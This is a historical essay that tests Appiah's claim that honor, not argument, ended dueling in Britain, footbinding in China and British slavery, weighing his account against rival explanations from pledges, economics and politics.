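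The comparison with the Continent raises a harder objection. In France after 1870, supporters of the new republic made dueling part of their ideal of manhood, and it spread well beyond the old nobility. Many people ridiculed it, including Mark Twain, who joked that the French duel was dangerous because it took place outdoors, where the combatants might catch cold. Banks cites an Italian count of 3,918 duels between 1879 and 1899, which killed twenty people. Dueling nevertheless survived in both countries into the twentieth century. Perhaps new participants lower a practice's prestige only where people value it for keeping others out, as Appiah thinks the British aristocracy did. That would preserve his account of Britain, but it would mean that vulgarity and ridicule are not, in general, enough to end dueling.

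### The 1840s

Opponents of dueling organized in the years between Wellington's duel and the practice's collapse in the 1840s. *Dueling, Conflicting Masculinities, and the Victorian Gentleman* (Masterson, 2017) describes an Association for the Discouragement of Duelling, formed in early 1842, which recruited men by personal invitation and campaigned through circulars and letters to newspapers. A second association, formed in 1843, was open to subscribers and also boasted of its members' high rank. That year, a man killed his brother-in-law in a duel, which helped campaigners argue that a gentleman's duty to his family came before his honor.

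In 1844 the army stopped paying pensions to the widows of officers who died in duels, and new articles of war stated that an honorable man apologizes for an insult and accepts an apology. Hardinge, Wellington's second in 1829, was again the minister responsible and spoke to the House of Commons about the measures. Wellington was commander-in-chief. Queen Victoria publicly condemned dueling that year. Parliament passed no general law against it, and the prime minister, Sir Robert Peel, refused to debate one, noting that public opinion strongly influenced juries.

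Deaths among English duelists stopped almost at once, although historians disagree about the last one. David Brion Davis, a historian of slavery, wrote in his review of Appiah for The New York Review of Books that one English gentleman killed another as late as 1852. He seems to have combined two duels from that year. In May, Colonel Romilly and George Smythe, both candidates for Parliament in Canterbury, fought what Masterson calls the last documented duel between Englishmen in England, and both survived. In October, one French exile killed another near Windsor. Most accounts treat this as the last fatal duel in England. The last Englishman to die in a duel was probably James Seton, whom an officer of marines shot near Gosport in 1845.

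This timing suggests that the campaign and the army's rules mattered a good deal. They might have worked partly through honor. When peers and senior officers signed a statement against dueling, a young officer who refused a challenge could point to men whose respect he wanted. This is close to Appiah's mechanism, except that insiders organized the change in the code.

The older code of honor outlived the duels. A Captain Robertson of the Fourth Dragoon Guards failed to challenge a man who had publicly threatened to horsewhip him. His fellow officers tried to drive him out of the regiment, and in 1862, ten years after Romilly and Smythe had fought, the army put him on trial for conduct unbecoming an officer and a gentleman. He was acquitted, and much of the press sympathized with him, but several newspapers regretted that nothing had replaced the duel as an answer to insults. Masterson concludes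 that a Victorian gentleman should not fight a duel, "provided he was unafraid to do so". If so, British gentlemen still admired the willingness to duel well after they had given up dueling.

### The duel as a test of character

Allen and Reed (2006), in *The Duel of Honor*, offer an economic explanation that doesn't depend on a change in moral feeling. When men still fought duels, patrons filled high government posts with people they trusted. A patron couldn't directly see a candidate's social capital, meaning his investment in ties to the elite. But a man who had invested heavily would risk being shot to keep his place, while a man who had invested little would walk away. Dueling therefore screened out men with little to lose. This would explain why trivial insults could lead to duels, why some classes of men could not take part, and why duels could become less deadly and still be useful,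 since the point was to face the risk.

Allen and Reed say that the theory accounts for the fall of dueling as well as its rise, since it implies that duels should disappear once patrons no longer need them as a screen. The theory fits the timing in Britain only loosely. An official report recommended civil service examinations in 1854, but the government did not open most posts to competition until 1870, well after the duels had ended. Patronage had been weakening for decades before that, so the theory could still be part of the explanation. It also can't easily explain why so many duelists were army officers with no prospect of high civil office. But it shows that gentlemen may have had practical reasons to follow the code, and that those reasons could lapse without anyone coming to see dueling as shameful.

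### What Davis's objection leaves standing

Davis accepts that for centuries moral and rational arguments did almost nothing to stop dueling, and he finds Appiah convincing on the changes in social class. But he thinks these changes gave the old moral and legal arguments "new pragmatic force", and he can't see why Appiah treats argument as irrelevant. He adds that Appiah doesn't say where the new kind of honor came from or whether it lasted.

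On this view, an officer in 1785 could agree completely with Paley and still have to fight, because his regiment would shun him if he refused. By 1845 an officer who agreed with Paley could cite the army's own rules to refuse. The argument was the same, but an officer risked much less by acting on it. Critics were still using it in 1861, when the *Morning Chronicle* objected that dueling insulted the laws of God and broke the laws of man, which was roughly the case that Trent and Bacon had made.

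Appiah's claim that no new argument ended dueling still stands, and Davis doesn't dispute it. Appiah's claim that ridicule did more than morality lacks sufficient evidence. The jokes, like the arguments, were old, ridicule failed to end dueling in France and Italy, and the moral case moved some of the people who organized against dueling in the 1840s. Honor explains very well why gentlemen kept fighting after they had lost the argument. But several things made it easier to refuse a challenge, including the press, the middle class, the campaigners and the army, and we can't tell from Appiah's account how much each contributed.

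## The end of footbinding in China

A Chinese mother who refused to bind her daughter's feet risked her daughter's marriage, whereas an officer who refused a duel risked his own standing. Some people therefore continued footbinding even though they thought it useless. Appiah attributes the end of footbinding mainly to national shame. The political scientist Gerry Mackie credits pledges between families, and the anthropologists Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates credit cheap factory yarn and cloth.

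### What binding did to the foot

Binding usually began when a girl was between five and eight. An older woman of the family bent the four smaller toes under the sole, forced the sole toward the heel, and wrapped the foot tightly in long strips of cloth. According to *Foot-Binding* (Cartwright, 2017), she loosened and retightened the bandages every month until the girl reached her early teens. The aim was a foot 7.5 to 10 centimeters long. Girls developed ulcers and gangrene, and some lost toes. Mackie (1996), in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, repeats a hard-to-check estimate that perhaps 10 percent of girls died.

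Footbinding caused permanent damage. *Consequences of foot binding among older women in Beijing, China* (1997) studied women aged 70 and over. Those with bound feet were more likely to fall and less able to squat or to stand up from a chair without help, and their hip bones were about 5 percent less dense.

The earliest clear record of footbinding is an eleventh-century poem praising a dancer in "the palace style". The custom spread from the palace to the court, then the upper classes, and eventually ordinary families, with smaller feet marking higher rank. Mackie says it was normal by the Ming dynasty (1368–1644) and affected 50 to 80 percent of Chinese women in 1835, depending on the place. The exceptions were mostly poor families who needed women to work in fields or workshops.

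Poor parents had a practical reason to copy the rich. Justus Doolittle, a missionary whose 1865 book Mackie cites, reported that many poor families struggled on very little so that their daughters could have small feet and be better provided for later. He also met Chinese people who opposed binding as useless but felt they had to do it to secure a proper marriage.

### Arguments and bans before 1890

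The poet Yuan Mei (1716–1797) publicly opposed footbinding, and Confucian scholars disliked its association with entertainers. Confucian teaching also forbade mutilating the body. According to Mackie, influential liberal scholars condemned the practice throughout the nineteenth century without any visible effect.

The government had also tried to ban footbinding. The Manchus, who took Beijing in 1644 and founded the Qing dynasty, did not bind their daughters' feet, but histories disagree about when they tried to stop others from doing so. Cartwright describes a ban in 1645 and another in 1662, which the Kangxi emperor withdrew in 1668 because he was failing to make parents comply. Mackie dates the failed attempt to 1665 and adds an edict of 1847 that also failed. Davis, in The New York Review of Books, places the early bans under the Ming, which must be a mistake, since the emperors who issued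 them were Manchus.

According to New World Encyclopedia's *Bound feet*, the Manchus forbade their own women to bind their feet, but these women wore "flower bowl" shoes that gave the illusion of tiny feet. So even Manchu women, whose rulers condemned the custom, wanted the look. The bans threatened parents with punishment but did not change what other families wanted in a bride.

### Defeat, missionaries and Kang Youwei

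Appiah credits national honor with ending the deadlock over footbinding. After Japan defeated China in 1895, many of the scholars who staffed the government concluded that the country had to learn from abroad. In 1898 Kang Youwei, a leading reformer, sent the emperor a memorial asking him to ban footbinding and warning that the practice made China ridiculous. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt notes in his *Review of The Honor Code* that foreigners were photographing women's tiny feet and sending the pictures around the world.

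Earlier work by missionaries helped end footbinding. In 1874 local missionaries founded the first anti-footbinding society, for their converts, and in 1895 Western women in Shanghai founded the Natural Foot Society to reach the non-Christian elite. Missionaries also wrote for newspapers and magazines that scholars read. Chinese reformers stressed that nobody had bound feet in the time of Confucius, so a patriot could give up the custom without rejecting his own civilization.

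The Chinese movement that followed the defeat was largely a movement of men. Zhang, in *男人的不纏足運動* ("The men's anti-footbinding movement"), cites a count of 76 reform societies reported between 1895 and 1898, of which 15 were concerned with footbinding. In Hunan province alone, he found 1,060 named members. He thinks the issue was hardly urgent next to political, economic and military reform, and he is struck by the reformers' enthusiasm for it. Their enthusiasm is good evidence for collective honor, because these men had never had bound feet and their sudden interest came straight after a national humiliation.

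The empress dowager Cixi ended the emperor's reforms in September 1898, and Kang fled the country. In 1902 the court issued an edict urging people to give up binding, but Davis says Kang's memorial played no part in prompting it. After the revolution of 1911, Sun Yat-sen's new government banned the practice outright. Davis dates the ban to 1911 and Mackie to 1912, which is more likely because Sun only took office that January. Appiah argues that once high-status families had stopped binding, the practice lost its appeal for those below them, which he describes as a "cascade downwards of unbinding".

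The cascade was slow to reach some places. Miao's (2019) *軍閥政權與身體政治* covers Henan province from 1927 to 1929, when the warlord Feng Yuxiang set up a government office to make women unbind their feet, about fifteen years after the national ban. The office achieved little, and Miao argues that it helped unite defenders of the old order with Feng's military rivals. According to the government's own account, one of those rivals slaughtered the office's workers. By then China's governments had come to see footbinding as shameful, but evidently many Henan villages had not.

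### Was Kang's argument new?

Appiah holds that nobody ended footbinding by discovering a new argument against it. Davis objects that Kang made two "new and important" points, namely that footbinding produced weak offspring and that China now had to compete with other nations.

Kang argued, roughly, that Europeans and Americans were strong because their mothers did not bind their feet. China had to compete with them, he reasoned, so "to transmit weak offspring is perilous", and the emperor should ban the practice. This is quite different from the complaint that binding is cruel. It also contradicted a belief that supported the custom, since Mackie reports that many Chinese thought binding promoted health and fertility. The point about competition would have been much less persuasive before China began losing wars to industrial powers.

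So Davis seems right that the argument was new, but it was also poor. Children do not inherit bound feet. A mother's injuries could have affected her pregnancies, but the countries Kang compared also differed in diet, medicine and industry.

Appiah can still say that reformers had no new moral argument about what binding did to girls. But their new argument, that binding weakened the country, does not fit his account of honor well, because a country can be weak without being ridiculous. Kang appealed to both shame and fear of foreign power in the same memorial, and we can't tell from it which moved his readers.

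### Why a family could not stop alone

Mackie thinks footbinding lasted because it was a convention, a practice that each family followed because enough others did. He compares it to driving on the left. When Sweden switched to the right one Sunday morning in 1967, all drivers had to switch together, because anyone who had switched alone to demonstrate the advantages would probably have been killed.

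Suppose, using invented numbers, that binding is worth 0 points to a family when every family binds. Not binding is then worth −30, because the harm to the daughter's marriage prospects outweighs the great pain she is spared. As more families stop binding, a daughter with natural feet has more possible husbands, so not binding gains value. Binding also gains a little, because small feet become a rarer distinction.

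| Other families that have left | Value of binding | Value of natural feet | Result of leaving alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 1 | −26 | loses 27 |
| 40 percent | 8 | 2 | loses 6 |
| 80 percent | 16 | 34 | gains 18 |

With these numbers, the two choices are equally good for a family when half of the other families have given up binding. Mackie calls this the tipping point. Below it, families drift back to binding, and above it, all of them give it up.

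Suppose that when 5 percent have abandoned footbinding, a preacher persuades a mother that natural feet are worth 10 points more than she thought. She would still lose 17 points by leaving her daughter's feet unbound, so she binds them. Someone who saw only her conduct would conclude that the sermon had not changed her mind.

When 40 percent of families have stopped binding, each of them would still do better by going back to it (8 points instead of 2), even though they are slightly better off than when everyone was binding (2 points instead of 0). A joint promise can therefore help all of them. Members of the anti-footbinding societies pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet, and both parts mattered. If the 40 percent promise only the part about daughters, each family is tempted to cheat. Mackie says that breaking a public pledge damaged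 a family's honor, which would have discouraged cheating. The promise about sons also removes 40 percent of the possible husbands for every girl with bound feet. If that lowers the value of binding by 10 points, from 8 to −2, natural feet become the better choice, even for families that never signed.

Appiah also admires the pledge. In a 2010 article quoted in *How does repugnance change over time?* (2010), he wrote that it "created both unbound women and men who would marry them". He and Mackie disagree less than they may seem to, because shame could explain why the first families wanted to sign, and the pledge could explain how they were able to stop footbinding.

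Persuasion also matters in Mackie's model. The reformers explained that the rest of the world didn't bind women's feet, and they publicized the harms of binding. Suppose this raises the value of natural feet by 5 points and lowers the value of binding by 5 for everyone. The tipping point then falls from half of families to a third, so a group of 40 percent would already be past it. Mackie therefore advises reformers to measure their progress by people's attitudes, because a successful campaign may not change anyone's behavior until the convention collapses.

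Centuries of criticism did not end footbinding, but they might have made it easier to end, which matters for Appiah's claim about argument. Doolittle's acquaintances thought binding useless and did it anyway. Their attitude is some evidence that criticism was having this effect, but nobody surveyed Chinese opinion at the time.

The movement's small size raises doubt about how much the pledges did to end footbinding. The Chinese society founded in Shanghai in 1897 eventually claimed 300,000 members, less than one person in a thousand in a country of around 400 million. Mackie argues that families looked for husbands and wives locally, so a small group could tip a small marriage market, whose members might then influence neighboring ones. That is plausible for educated families in a city such as Shanghai or Changsha, but it is harder to believe that a thousand members in Hunan could lead the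 rest of the province to follow their example.

### What the Tinghsien figures count

The most cited evidence that footbinding ended suddenly comes from Tinghsien, a conservative rural district about 125 miles south of Beijing. Mackie writes that the share of its population with bound feet fell from 99 percent in 1889 to 94 percent in 1899 and zero in 1919. Davis repeats these figures in his review. But Appiah's 2010 article, quoted in Big Think's *How to Change Society*, uses Mackie's example to say that 99 percent of women born before 1890 had bound feet and none born after 1919 did.

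Appiah's version must be correct. The sociologist Sidney Gamble published the figures in 1943 from a survey taken in 1929. This appears to be the survey of 515 families, with 1,736 women and girls, that Li (2015), in *二三十年代冀中农村性比例失衡的实证分析*, uses to study sex ratios in the district. Cartwright reports that nearly all the women over 40 had bound feet, as did about half of all females. Women over 40 in 1929 were born before 1890, which matches the 99 percent figure. If no woman in the district had bound feet in 1919, half of all females there could hardly have had them ten years later.

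The correction puts the decline of footbinding in Tinghsien later. Girls born in the late 1890s reached the usual age for binding between about 1902 and 1907, and about 94 percent of them still had their feet bound. By then the Natural Foot Society was several years old and the court had issued its edict. Binding collapsed among girls who reached that age over roughly the next twenty years. That was still fast for a custom that had lasted most of a millennium, but it came after the first enthusiasm for reform.

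The zero is also less certain than it looks, because girls born after 1919 were all under ten in 1929, and the youngest had not yet reached the age at which binding normally began. Tinghsien was also not typical of all places. In the Beijing study, 38 percent of women aged 80 and over had bound feet, as did 18 percent of women in their seventies, who were born mostly in the 1910s and 1920s.

### Handwork and factory cloth

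The timing in Tinghsien fits a rival explanation, in which the main cause was the arrival of cheap factory yarn and cloth. Bossen and Gates argue in *Bound Feet, Young Hands* that binding kept small girls sitting still at work their families needed, such as spinning and weaving, and that parents had no reason to bind their daughters' feet once factories made that work worthless.

Bossen and Gates drew on interviews with about 1,800 elderly women at village sites in eight provinces. The interviewers asked what work the women had done as girls and whether they had had bound feet. In 2008, an eighty-year-old in Shaanxi whom *Bound Feet, Young Hands* calls "Lovely Flower" recalled spinning yarn for people who brought her the cotton and paid her in money or steamed bread. When she was young she also wove straw hats, which her father sold at the market. Her memories show that handwork could bring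 a family money and food, but they don't show that parents bound their daughters' feet for that reason.

Bossen and Gates found that girls who earned income from handwork had about 2.1 times the odds of having bound feet. Families also kept binding for about five years longer where girls earned money from textiles. The anthropologist Melissa Brown and a colleague reanalyzed mostly the same interviews and found a smaller effect. After adjusting for factors such as birth year, household wealth and whether the mother had bound feet, they found that girls who made goods for sale were 1.24 times as likely to have bound feet.

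Some of this gap may arise because the studies express their results differently. Suppose 60 percent of girls who did no paid handwork had bound feet. Multiplying their odds by 2.1 would raise the share to about 76 percent, only 1.27 times as high. But this can't explain the gap in Sichuan, where Bossen and Gates found odds about 2.5 times as high and the reanalysis found almost no difference.

Other findings cast doubt on the campaign's role in ending footbinding. About two-thirds of the women in Brown's data had known as girls that the government prohibited binding, but they were no less likely than the others to have had bound feet. Gates had earlier told Mackie that her informants almost never recalled hearing propaganda against the practice. Mackie accepted that this was a serious point, but replied that the reformers could have influenced villagers indirectly, through the example of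 the elite. He also thought the two accounts were compatible, because families openly weighed a better marriage for a daughter against the need for her heavy labor.

Brown suggested to the Harvard Gazette (2018) that a new road or railroad, rather than social pressure, stopped binding in the countryside. In a later review article, she reported that 99 percent of the women married, whether or not they had bound feet. If she is right about marriage, the 30-point penalty in the invented example looks too large, although a woman could marry and still make a worse match. The interviews give limited support to that possibility, since women with bound feet tended to marry into better-off families in Sichuan but not in the other regions studied. However, many of these women married when the custom was already collapsing, so their experience may be weak evidence of the risk their grandmothers faced.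 Mothers could also have feared a penalty that no longer existed. Mackie describes beliefs of this kind as traps, because people have too much to lose by testing them.

The labor account also has a gap. If binding was a way of keeping girls at the spinning wheel, one would expect girls with bound feet to have spun more, but Brown and her colleague found that they spun no more yarn per day than other girls. Mothers may have bound the girls who were going to do indoor work because the family lost less by binding them, without expecting them to work harder.

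### Later economic studies

Later studies mostly strengthen the case that work mattered. *Feet and Fabrication*, which compares two counties in Shaanxi, found that changes in textile production weakened the custom and contributed to its rapid end. In *The Shaping of a Gender Norm*, Fan and Wu (2023) use an economic model and archival data to show that families were more inclined to bind when men could rise in society, because such men were more desirable husbands, and less inclined when losing a daughter's labor would hurt the family more. In their account, families weighed marriage against work, much as Mackie suggested.

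The decline can be studied more closely in Taiwan, which Japan ruled from 1895, because officials there counted bound feet. According to *what led to the demise of foot binding*, the share of adult women with bound feet fell from 68 percent in 1905 to 11 percent in 1920. Fifteen years is too short for a new generation to account for most of that drop, so many women must have unbound their feet. Before 1905, campaigns by the colonial government and local elites had discouraged parents from binding their daughters' feet but had not persuaded women with bound feet to unbind them.

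The blog post *the end of footbinding in chinese* (2022) quotes an economic study that links the later unbinding to the rapid growth of sugarcane, which gave women field work. The colonial government also outlawed binding in 1915, in the middle of this period, which makes the causes harder to separate. Still, campaigns and wages plausibly affected different people. Parents deciding whether to bind a small girl's feet had to consider her marriage, while a woman who was already married no longer had that concern and could have removed her bandages to take paid work.

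### Testing the convention model on another practice

Mackie wrote about footbinding partly because he hoped to end female genital cutting in Africa, which he thought was the same kind of convention. He cites a 1980 survey of Somali university students in which 60 percent of the women wanted to abolish the practice, but 66 percent planned to have it done to their daughters. Doolittle's acquaintances were in much the same position. In 1998 Mackie learned that some villages in Senegal had reinvented the joint pledge without knowing of his article, and that neighboring villages were copying it.

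In *Female Genital Cutting Is Not a Social Coordination Norm* (2015), Efferson, Vogt and colleagues tested the theory more rigorously in 45 communities in Sudan's Gezira state. If families cut their daughters mainly because others do, then almost every family in a community should cut or almost none should, because anything in between is unstable. Parents might have answered questions about the practice dishonestly, so the researchers looked for henna on the feet of girls starting school, since families there paint a girl's feet with henna when she is cut. Rates varied fairly smoothly from one community to the next, with no such split, and families who cut their daughters lived alongside families who did not.

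The Sudanese test doesn't refute Mackie's account of China, where the custom, the marriage rules and the period were all different. Tinghsien, with a footbinding rate of 99 percent, looks much more like a convention than the Sudanese communities do. The rates of 50 to 80 percent that Mackie gives for 1835 look less like a convention. They might combine villages where everyone bound with villages where nobody did, or they might come from villages where some families had long chosen not to bind. Only figures for single villages could settle this.

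The Sudanese result weakens the argument from analogy. It also suggests a better model of footbinding, in which families have different tipping points because they differ in how much they need a daughter's labor, how much they mind her pain and how ambitious they are for her marriage. Some would stop as soon as yarn became cheap, and each family that stopped would make it a little easier for the next. Surveys from eleven African countries between 1992 and 2018 support a similar model for genital cutting, in which a family's decision often depends on both what others do and its own preferences.

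The evidence that shame and pledges helped end footbinding is strongest for educated, mostly urban families around 1900. In the villages, the loss of paid handwork explains more, and there is little sign that mothers were thinking about China's reputation. But the railroad that brought factory cloth to a village also brought news that people in the cities had stopped binding feet, and the interviews can't fully separate the effects of the cloth from those of the news.

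## The British abolition of the slave trade and slavery

Dueling and footbinding ended when the people who practiced them stopped, but British planters never gave up slavery willingly, and most of the people who campaigned against it had never owned a slave. An explanation therefore has to cover why so many Britons turned against a practice in which they had no direct part, and why Parliament, after decades of refusing, forced the planters to stop.

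### From a petition to emancipation

The Quakers, a Protestant group with no priesthood and no fixed creed, were the first community to question slaveholding consistently. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Christopher Leslie Brown, a historian of the British Empire, explains that any Quaker could speak at a meeting as a matter of conscience, so the majority could not silence the few who objected to slavery. By the 1770s Philadelphia's Quakers no longer allowed members to own slaves. They urged Quakers in London to lobby Parliament, but the Londoners, some of them rich and well connected, did not want to draw attention to themselves by attacking an institution on which the empire depended.

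They changed their minds after Britain lost its American colonies. In June 1783, 273 Quakers signed a petition asking Parliament to end the slave trade, and Parliament did nothing. In 1787 twelve men, nine of them Quakers, founded a London committee to campaign against the trade. They did not campaign against slavery itself. Brown says in Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change* that they expected slavery to decline steadily once planters could no longer buy people from Africa.

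The public campaign grew quickly. Parliament received about 100 petitions in 1788 and 519 in 1792, when some 390,000 people signed. Many families also gave up slave-grown sugar. Thomas Clarkson, the committee's traveling organizer, estimated that 300,000 people had done so, though nobody counted them. In 1792 the House of Commons voted to end the trade gradually, but the House of Lords blocked the measure. Britain then went to war with revolutionary France, whose radicals had embraced emancipation, which embarrassed the British abolitionists.

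The abolitionists succeeded after a change of government that had nothing to do with slavery. When the prime minister, William Pitt, died in 1806, several politicians who had long favored abolition joined the new government. During their year or so in office, Parliament stopped British traders from supplying slaves to foreign colonies and then, in 1807, ended the rest of the British slave trade. The Commons approved the 1807 act by 283 votes to 16.

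Slavery did not decline as the abolitionists had hoped. They asked for a register of slaves, to catch smugglers, and then for milder treatment. When the planters refused to cooperate, the abolitionists demanded gradual emancipation and finally immediate emancipation. The planters had powerful friends in the governments of the 1820s and sometimes drafted the regulations meant to restrain them. The Reform Act of 1832 gave more men the vote and brought in members of Parliament who had no obligations to the planters.

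In the last months of the campaign, 1.5 million people signed petitions. The act of 1833 freed about 800,000 people, although most had to keep working without pay for their former owners, as "apprentices", until 1838. The government paid the owners £20 million, about 40 percent of what it usually spent in a year, and paid the freed people nothing. Brown thinks that members of Parliament who found slavery horrible were still nervous about confiscating property, so they compensated the owners when they ended the right to own people.

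### Honor among nations, towns and workers

In his review for The New York Review of Books, David Brion Davis describes three ways in which Appiah thinks honor influenced this history. One concerns national honor. When American colonists claimed a natural right to liberty, British writers pointed out that the colonists held hundreds of thousands of people in slavery. The Americans replied that Britain was the world's greatest slave trader. Davis thinks Appiah should also have discussed Napoleon's restoration of slavery and the slave trade in the French empire, which allowed Britain to win honor by abolishing its own trade while at war with him.

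Appiah also points to local pride. The new industrial towns of the Midlands and the north of England competed to send Parliament the earliest or the largest petition. Manchester's first petition carried more than 10,000 names, in a town of fewer than 50,000 people.

His other example, which Davis calls decisive, concerns workers. For centuries the upper classes had looked down on manual labor. As the economy modernized, skilled workers and their employers wanted to give wage labor some dignity, but the success of colonial slavery suggested that hard physical work was fit only for slaves. Their resentment of this idea did not require sympathy for Africans, and Appiah told Reisz that British workers were often racist.

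These kinds of honor mattered at different times. The quarrel over national honor began before the antislavery movement, so it could have helped to start it. The workers' pride came later in the campaign, so it can't explain the petitions of 1788 or the act of 1807. Competition between towns could explain why the petitions grew so large, but a town wins credit with a petition only if people already admire the cause.

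Appiah (2024), in *Making Change*, describes abolitionists of many social classes as "ashamed of the slave trade". This shame differed from the workers' resentment because a Briton who felt it thought his country was wronging Africans.

### The credit for opposing slavery

Brown's book *Moral Capital* centers on the quarrel with America. Before the quarrel, he argues, people in Britain and its colonies mostly treated slavery as an unpleasant fact about how the world worked. Then each side blamed the other for it, though neither wanted abolition at the time. The accusations implied that particular people had chosen slavery and could have chosen otherwise. They also implied that opposing slavery showed good character, since taking part in it showed bad character. Brown calls the credit that people could earn this way moral capital.

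Others then took the accusations seriously. Anthony Benezet, a Philadelphia Quaker who sent antislavery pamphlets all over the colonies and England, noticed the colonists' talk of natural rights and asked about the natural rights of the people they enslaved. The idea of natural rights was centuries old, but European thinkers had not applied it to Africans in the Americas. Brown concludes that the idea would not have led to abolition by itself, and that the change was in how people used it politically.

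In Britain it was also easy to get credit for opposing slavery. Brown imagines a canvasser in Nottingham asking people whether they are for slavery or against it, and most of them signing because they had to give up nothing to do so. From 1787 people could also show their opinion by wearing jewelry set with a small ceramic medallion of a kneeling African in chains, made by the potter Josiah Wedgwood. According to Literary Hub's *How the Potter Josiah Wedgwood Created an Iconic Abolitionist Medallion*, Wedgwood had earlier accepted an order from a slave trader for a set of baths to please an African king.

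The American Philosophical Society's *Anti-Slavery Medallion* records that Benjamin Franklin thought the medallions might do as much good as the best written pamphlet. Wearing one displayed the wearer's virtue to other people, which seems to support Appiah, but it also spread the argument in the inscription, "Am I not a man and a brother?"

Brown's account supports Appiah on national honor, with a qualification. He told Asterisk that nobody can blame an opponent for something that neither side thinks is wrong. The accusations embarrassed people because they already vaguely felt that slavery was wrong, and honor gave them a reason to act on that feeling.

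### How easily it might not have happened

Brown also thinks the movement was unlikely to arise at all. He knows of no earlier campaign to end slavery as such, and of no slaveholding society in the Americas that gave it up because the owners no longer wanted it. The movement seems to have needed an unusual combination of circumstances. Pennsylvania's Quakers saw slavery firsthand, but slaves rarely made up more than a tenth of the population in the northern colonies, so the Quakers could imagine doing without it. Barbados also had many Quakers, but sugar and slavery dominated the island, and other colonists quickly silenced those who objected.

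Brown gives individuals considerable weight. Clarkson was in his mid-twenties when the committee formed, and in Brown's account he was looking for a way to make his name. He was the first to think there should be a national public movement against the trade, and he worked on little else until 1807. Brown believes that if Clarkson had died of smallpox as a boy, Britain might still have had an antislavery movement, but a different one.

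Brown thinks success became much more likely once the movement existed. Abolitionists lobbied Parliament for nearly fifty years, so they were ready whenever a friendly government appeared.

He admits that nobody can prove a claim about what would have happened otherwise. The lack of a precedent is weak evidence, since the first instance of anything lacks one. His claim that no country abolished slavery independently of Britain's example or power is too strong. Haiti abolished it independently, and the historian Sean Wilentz notes that Vermont outlawed adult slavery in 1777 and Pennsylvania passed a gradual emancipation law in 1780, before Britain had a movement. These American cases suggest that abolition could begin in more than one place. But they arose from the same quarrel with Britain, and often from the same Quaker networks, so they don't show that abolition would have happened without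 that quarrel or those networks.

### Was slavery already failing?

If Britain abolished slavery because it had stopped being profitable, honor and argument would explain little of the change. The historian Eric Williams made the economic case in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), arguing that profits from slavery had helped to pay for Britain's industrial revolution. In his account, the American Revolutionary War then began an irreversible decline in Britain's Caribbean colonies. The colonies survived on protective duties, which led to overproduction and made sugar expensive in Britain. Williams argued that industrial capitalists wanted free trade and no longer needed the planters, so Britain abolished the slave trade and then slavery.

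From the 1970s, Roger Anstey, Seymour Drescher and David Eltis checked this against the records of trade and production. They found that the British slave system was growing at the start of the nineteenth century. Drescher called his book *Econocide* because he thought abolishing the trade was economic suicide for an important part of the British economy.

The British sugar industry lost its market because abolition cut off its supply of workers, not because it was already in decline. Kaufmann and Pape collect some of the figures in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999). British ships carried 52 percent of the enslaved people taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies grew 55 percent of the world's sugar in 1805–1806. Both shares were rising. After abolition, sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter over thirty-five years,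 while production in competing slave economies more than tripled. By 1850 Britain's share of world sugar had dropped to 15 percent.

Most specialists now reject Williams's claim that declining profits caused abolition, though parts of his argument still have support. Brown says that Barbados had become less profitable, that there were strategic reasons for ending the trade in 1807, and that historians should reexamine the links between industrialization and abolition.

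People's beliefs about their interests also matter. Davis notes that most British leaders expected free labor to prove superior in the end, so they saw no lasting conflict between their moral views and their economic interests. The availability of wage labor is central to the philosopher Nigel Pleasants's account of abolition. The planters predicted that free labor would fail in the sugar islands, and Brown thinks they were largely right.

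### What abolition cost Britain

Britain went well beyond ending its own trade. For sixty years it bribed, pressed and sometimes forced other countries to stop, and it kept warships off West Africa, South America and the Caribbean to catch slavers. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that the whole effort, emancipation included, cost Britain 1.78 percent of its national income a year from 1808 to 1867. Their estimate has eight parts:

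| Source of the loss | Percent of national income a year |
|---|---|
| The slave trade itself, including goods sold to slave traders | 0.55 |
| Lost exports to the British West Indies | 0.54 |
| Higher sugar prices in Britain | 0.24 |
| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23 |
| Lost exports to West Africa | 0.17 |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09 |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08 |
| Naval, legal and diplomatic costs | 0.05 |

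These items add up to 1.95 percent, which exceeds Kaufmann and Pape's total by exactly the figure for exports to West Africa. They may have left that figure out to avoid counting the same goods twice.

For comparison, Norway, the most generous donor of foreign aid between 1975 and 1996, gave 1 percent of its income a year. About 5,000 Britons also died, mostly of disease on the African coast. The campaign led to war scares with the United States and Spain and to a short war against Brazil. Kaufmann and Pape credit British efforts with ending about 80 percent of the Atlantic slave trade.

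The total is less certain than the figures for deaths or compensation, because most of it is lost trade, which depends on a guess about how much trade Britain would have had without abolition. The government's direct spending on warships, courts, diplomats and compensation came to only 0.14 percent a year. A voter in 1840 could see the warships and might have noticed the price of sugar, but could not see the lost exports.

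No one in 1807 chose to pay what Britain's campaign against the slave trade eventually cost, because British abolitionists wrongly expected other countries to follow quickly. The cost is therefore better evidence about why Britain persisted than about why it began. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) describes a study by Gwee and Tan of parliamentary votes on whether to end the naval patrols, which were controversial because they were expensive. In the study, principled opposition to the slave trade was the dominant factor explaining who voted to keep them. This counts against a purely economic explanation, but it doesn't separate moral conviction from national honor, because a member could have voted for the patrols out of either.

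Kaufmann and Pape propose a different motive from both. In their account, the core of the movement consisted of middle-class Protestants outside the Church of England, who cared less about foreigners than about rooting out corruption in English society, of which the slave trade was one example. They succeeded when the major parties were closely matched and one of them needed their support. Kaufmann and Pape call this bargain a "saintly logroll". If so, people supported a costly moral policy abroad because they saw it as part of reforming their own country. This motive is close to Appiah's collective honor because it concerns what kind of country Britain was, but these reformers worried mostly about sin and corruption, not about what other nations thought.

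### Revolts in Haiti and Jamaica

Enslaved people had opposed slavery all along. They ran away, founded settlements beyond the planters' reach, and sometimes rebelled, although the punishments included mutilation. Brown finds it surprising that they rebelled at all.

In 1791 enslaved people rose in Saint-Domingue, the richest slave colony in the Americas. They defeated the French, and in 1804 the colony became the independent state of Haiti. In Britain the revolt both hurt and helped the abolitionists. Planters blamed it on abolitionist agitation, which helped them resist the bills of the 1790s. It also made slavery more profitable for British planters by removing their largest competitor. But thousands of British soldiers had died trying to conquer the colony, and abolitionists could now argue that every shipload of captives made another revolt more likely.

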